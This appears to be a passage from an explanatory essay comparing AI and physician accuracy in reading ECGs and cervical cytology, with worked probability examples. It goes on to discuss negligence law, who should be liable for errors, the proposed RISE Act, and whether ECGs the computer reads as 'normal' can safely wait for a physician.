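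Cardiologists may still outperform machines across the full range of ordinary ECG diagnoses. In *CODE-II* (2025), 20 cardiologists who had each read at least 100 ECGs averaged 0.966 out of 1 on a measure that penalizes both missed and false findings, while the AI model scored 0.706. However, the cardiologists' readings helped create the answer key, and the researchers acknowledge that the comparison isn't entirely fair. General-purpose chatbots are much worse. The best one in *CardioBench* (2026) scored 20.15 on ECG interpretation, its weakest task.

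*Artificial intelligence for direct-to-physician reporting of ambulatory electrocardiography* (Johnson, Zadrozniak and colleagues, 2025) compared AI with technicians, using recordings from 14,606 patients who wore a heart monitor for about two weeks on average. The AI missed a dangerous rhythm in 3.2 of every 1,000 patients and technicians missed one in 44.3, although the AI raised more than twice as many false alarms. This is strong evidence for using AI to search long recordings, which cardiologists don't have time to do themselves.

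In cervical cytology, researchers have often tested a person working with AI, so the results can't show whether AI alone would be better. Stanek-Widera, Borowczak and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Cervical Cytology*, describe a study in which AI-assisted readers found precancerous changes as often as skilled cytologists did, with fewer false alarms, but they conclude that AI should assist experts and not replace them. *A bibliometric analysis and visualization of trends in cervical cancer screening technologies* reports that readings with Genius, the newer digital system, matched the original diagnosis in 62.1% of cases, compared with 55.8% for readings with ordinary microscopes, though the original diagnosis could have been wrong.

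### What should a physician do when the machine disagrees?

Suppose a machine and a physician both read 10,000 ECGs and answer one yes-or-no question about each, such as whether the patient is having a heart attack. The machine is right 95% of the time and the physician 85%. Their errors are independent, so the physician is as likely to be wrong on a tracing the machine misreads as on any other.

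| | Physician right | Physician wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Machine right | 8,075 | 1,425 |
| Machine wrong | 425 | 75 |

The physician and the machine disagree about 1,850 tracings, and the machine is right on 1,425 of them, or 77%. The physician makes 1,500 errors if she always trusts her own reading and 500 if she always defers to the machine. Always deferring is clearly better, but 425 of those 500 errors are on tracings she had read correctly.

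A second opinion could recover some of them. If an equally good physician, whose errors are also independent, reads the disputed tracings and agrees with the first, the two are right about 63% of the time. Letting the majority decide would leave about 350 errors instead of 500. In practice, physicians tend to miss the same things, so the gain would be smaller. For example, all three cardiologists in the study by Zimmerli and colleagues missed one blocked artery that the software caught.

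Machines and physicians also make some of the same errors, since a blurred tracing is hard for both. If the physician also misreads 400 of the machine's 500 errors, they disagree about only 1,200 tracings, and the machine is right on 1,100 of them (92%). If they never make the same mistake, the machine is still right in 75% of disagreements, the lowest figure possible with these two accuracy rates. A physician who overrules the machine therefore needs a reason specific to the case, such as something she knows about the patient.

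What the physician knows about the patient can change the answer. The next table is based on the assumptions that the same accuracy rates apply to patients with and without a heart attack, and that neither reader has taken the symptoms into account.

| Chance of a heart attack before the ECG | Machine right if it reads "infarct" and the physician reads "normal" | Machine right if it reads "normal" and the physician reads "infarct" |
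|---|---|---|
| 2% | 6% | 99% |
| 50% | 77% | 77% |
| 80% | 93% | 46% |

In a patient with an 80% chance of a heart attack, a physician who sees an infarct is slightly more likely to be right than a machine that prints "normal". In a low-risk patient, a warning that the physician disagrees with is nearly always false. But the remaining 6% chance of a heart attack is high enough to justify a troponin test, so she can reasonably reject the machine's diagnosis and still act on the warning.

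This calculation also supports reading the tracing before looking at the printout. The junior doctors in Novotny's experiment accepted about a third of the wrong suggestions they saw. If the physician in the example did the same with the 425 machine errors she would otherwise catch, she would catch only about 283.

### Is it negligent not to defer?

In *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, Berz (2026) argues that under English law, overruling a better machine does not by itself make a physician careless. Berz, a legal scholar at Oxford, writes about machine-learning tools, not older rule-based programs. A patient's lawyer could use the 77% figure to argue the opposite, but she says a court has to decide whether this physician acted reasonably with this patient, which can't be determined from average performance. A program that beats the average physician may not beat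 a good one. If the physician in the example were right 97% of the time, the machine would be right in only 37% of their disagreements.

Berz also worries that a program can improve results overall while doing worse for patients who were rare in its training data. A rule that physicians always defer to the program would accept worse results for those patients in exchange for a better average.

She would expect a physician to follow an AI reading only if regulators had approved the tool and a body such as NICE, which evaluates treatments and technology for the National Health Service, had endorsed it. The tool must also suit the patient, and the physician must be able to understand in clinical terms why it reached its conclusion. A physician who departs from the reading when these conditions are met should have to explain why. Evidence that the tool performs badly on similar patients could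 be a good enough reason, but general unease about AI would not be.

Froomkin and colleagues took the opposing view in a 2019 article that Berz quotes, predicting that malpractice law will require the use of machines in some fields once they are demonstrably better than human diagnosticians. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, likewise told Physicians Practice that AI "could eventually redefine the standard of care". She cited Tobia's experiment with mock jurors. But the preference for following AI had weakened by 2023, and jurors' sympathies don't define the legal standard. David Simon, a law professor at Northeastern University, thinks the change depends on how many physicians use the technology and will come one subspecialty at a time.

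Berz also accepts that what is optional today may become part of ordinary competence. So the disagreement is mostly about whether superior accuracy is enough or the profession must endorse the tool first. Courts sometimes move ahead of the profession. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), the Washington Supreme Court found two ophthalmologists negligent for not giving a simple glaucoma test to a patient under 40, although their profession didn't require it at that age. Few courts have followed that decision, which suggests most judges would wait for physicians to adopt an AI tool.

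Berz's requirement of an understandable explanation makes sense if a physician must agree with a machine, but less sense if she only has to investigate its warning. If software warns of a blocked artery in a man with chest pain, his physician can repeat the ECG without knowing how the software reached that conclusion. Berz partly accepts this, since she says that an unexplained prediction may call for further inquiry when the consequences could be grave. A court could therefore reasonably find a physician careless for ignoring the warning long before it required her to accept the diagnosis.

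To prove any of this, the patient needs to know what the machine printed. English courts can hold missing evidence against a party that had a duty to keep it. In *Keefe v The Isle of Man Steam Packet Co* (2010), an employer had failed to take required noise measurements, so the court judged the worker's evidence more generously. Berz argues that courts could treat a hospital's missing AI records the same way. The European Union's AI Act requires users of high-risk systems to keep automatic logs for at least six months. Six months may be long enough for a missed heart attack, but a woman may not learn of a missed cervical abnormality for years.

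### Who should pay for the errors that remain?

Even a physician who handles disagreements well will sign some wrong reports. There are several ways to decide who bears the cost.

| Rule | Who pays | What it encourages | What an injured patient must prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the physician liable | The physician, her insurer or her employer | Careful reading of high-risk tracings, or defensive review | The physician was negligent and caused the harm |
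| Make the hospital or maker liable for machine errors | The hospital or maker | Better software, staffing and record-keeping | The machine's error caused the harm |
| Protect a physician who documents an independent reading | The patient, unless someone else is liable | Reading the tracing before the printout | The physician skipped a required step, or someone else was at fault |
| No-fault compensation | A public fund or insurance pool | Little extra care, unless the scheme also investigates errors | The error caused an injury that the scheme covers |

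Keeping the physician liable gives the patient an obvious person to sue. It also makes sense while the physician can catch the machine's errors. But if she does best by deferring to the machine, she will sign 500 wrong reports in the example, and the threat of a lawsuit won't help her identify them. Physicians Practice cites a 2024 paper that warned clinicians could become "liability sinks" for AI, exposed to the most legal risk despite having little control over how companies build it.

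A hospital can do more about those errors because it chooses the software and decides who reads the tracings. Berz mentions a proposal by the legal scholar Phillip Morgan to create vicarious liability for AI by statute. Such a law would need to define when a machine's error counts as negligent. One possible test is whether a competent human reader would have made the same mistake. Under that test, a patient could recover damages if the program missed an obvious heart attack on her tracing, even if it was excellent on average.

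This shouldn't discourage hospitals from using AI if the AI is better, though hospitals might complain that it would. A hospital that had to pay for every error would pay for 500 with the machine and 1,500 with the physician alone. Making the manufacturer liable would have a similar effect through the price of the software, and would avoid some of the current barriers to suing manufacturers. But surgeons in Gerke's focus groups in the United States and Europe were skeptical of holding manufacturers liable without a clear defect. Some wanted shared responsibility when a physician had properly followed the AI.

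A safe harbour, meaning legal protection for anyone who follows a set procedure, would suit ECG reading fairly well. A physician who honestly recorded her own reading, then saw the machine's, and then entered a final one would not be liable for an ordinary mistake. This would preserve the independence that makes her opinion useful. However, she could click "normal" on every tracing before revealing the printout, so the hospital would have to test her with old tracings that contain known errors. The injured patient would also lose a defendant, which is hard to justify unless the hospital remains liable.

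No-fault compensation, as in New Zealand and Sweden, helps far more patients, but it must be funded. In the earlier example of the value of careful review, one injured patient in 50 received $400,000. Dividing that money among all 50 would give each $8,000, plus a share of whatever the scheme saved on lawyers. Berz suggests limited no-fault schemes or proportionate liability, which divides responsibility by each party's contribution to the risk, for areas where opaque AI makes it impractical to work out who was at fault. ECGs seldom present that problem, because experts can examine the tracing afterwards.

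For ECGs, the most sensible arrangement is probably a safe harbour for the physician combined with liability for the hospital. The physician would have a reason to read independently, and the patient could still recover damages.

### The RISE Act

Congress could instead give makers more protection. Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming introduced the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act in June 2025. Her bill would protect AI developers from civil liability for errors when a licensed professional, such as a physician, uses their product to serve a client. To qualify, a developer would have to publish and keep current documentation of how the model works and what its limits are. Developers could still be liable for recklessness or willful misconduct. The bill has not become law and will lapse in January 2027 if Congress doesn't pass it by then.

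The disclosure requirement is useful, since Berz also thinks physicians need to know a tool's limits before they can use it responsibly. But the immunity would move costs to people who can do less about them. In the earlier $1 million award, the physician, the hospital or the patient would bear the maker's 30% share. The bill also depends on a professional being able to judge the AI's output, which is reasonable when a cardiologist can see the mistake on the tracing, but much less so when the AI detects patterns she can't see.

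### Can a "normal" ECG wait for a physician?

Some researchers have suggested that when the computer reads a triage ECG as normal, staff need not interrupt a physician to look at it immediately. The physician would still read it when she saw the patient. Even this modest reliance on a machine is hard to prove safe.

Supporters rely on negative predictive value, here the share of "normal" readings that don't miss a serious problem. Hughes and colleagues (2017) calculated it as 99% (confidence interval 97 to 99%) from 222 "normal" ECGs. Deutsch and colleagues studied 2,275, including 1,105 that the computer called "otherwise normal". They reported 100% for STEMI, with a lower confidence limit of 99.6%, and concluded that such tracings could safely wait until a physician evaluated the patient.

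A high negative predictive value is easy to achieve when few patients have the disease. Only 1.9% of the Swedish patients in the study by Lindow and colleagues had a blocked artery, so a machine that printed "normal" on every ECG would have had a negative predictive value of about 98%. Deutsch's team looked for STEMI, which leaves out many blocked arteries, and did not follow patients after they left the hospital. Nearly 99% of the patients went home from the emergency department, and the team would not have counted a heart attack that happened the next day.

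Stephen Smith and Jesse McLaren, emergency physicians in Minnesota and Toronto, started instead with heart attacks and checked how the computer had read the ECGs. Kusterbeck's *Computer-Interpreted ECGs Sometimes Miss Acute Coronary Occlusion* describes their review of 536 emergency activations for suspected STEMI at two hospitals between 2016 and 2022. In 18 cases, the computer had labelled the first ECG "normal". Treating physicians recognized more than a third of these from the ECG in real time, and those patients were treated faster. Smith has also published nearly 40 cases in which he says the computer labelled an ECG normal despite signs of a blocked artery.

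*Should Emergency Physicians be interrupted by ECGs that are read as “Normal”*, a post on Dr. Smith's ECG Blog, describes a 30-year-old man with severe chest pain whose ECG was read as "normal." A physician looked at it anyway, became worried and ordered another 15 minutes later, which plainly showed a heart attack. The man had a completely blocked artery. Smith rightly criticizes the study of 222 tracings as far too small, but he misstates its result when he says the computer may miss 3% of significant abnormalities. The study's confidence interval means that up to 3% of the "normal" readings might be wrong. The share of abnormalities missed could be much higher or lower.

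Both sides' findings can be true. Suppose one "normal" reading in 1,000 misses a blocked artery, which is a negative predictive value of 99.9%. A study of 2,275 such readings would have about a one in ten chance of finding no missed blockages. A hospital that recorded 8,000 "normal" ECGs a year would have about eight patients with missed blockages, some of them in the waiting room.

A patient harmed by the delay would have little basis for suing a physician who had not yet received the tracing. She would sue the hospital over its policy, and her expert would cite the American Heart Association's advice on immediate screening. The hospital would cite Deutsch and, in England, might be able to rely on *Bolam*.

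Smith objects to conventional programs, not to machines in general. He has worked on AI for reading ECGs and told Kusterbeck that it is "the ultimate answer" for finding blocked arteries. But the Swedish results suggest that even his preferred software shouldn't clear patients by itself. Of the 24,031 people it marked negative, 224 (nearly 1%) had an occlusion.

A hospital that had to pay for the consequences would probably still have physicians look at each tracing immediately. At 30 seconds each and $240 an hour, reviewing 8,000 "normal" tracings would cost $16,000 a year. If physicians recognized a third of the eight blocked arteries, as they did in Toronto, two or three patients a year would be treated sooner. The true cost is higher because interruptions distract physicians from other patients. But even at five minutes per tracing, the hospital would spend about $160,000 a year, or roughly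 $60,000 per patient treated sooner.
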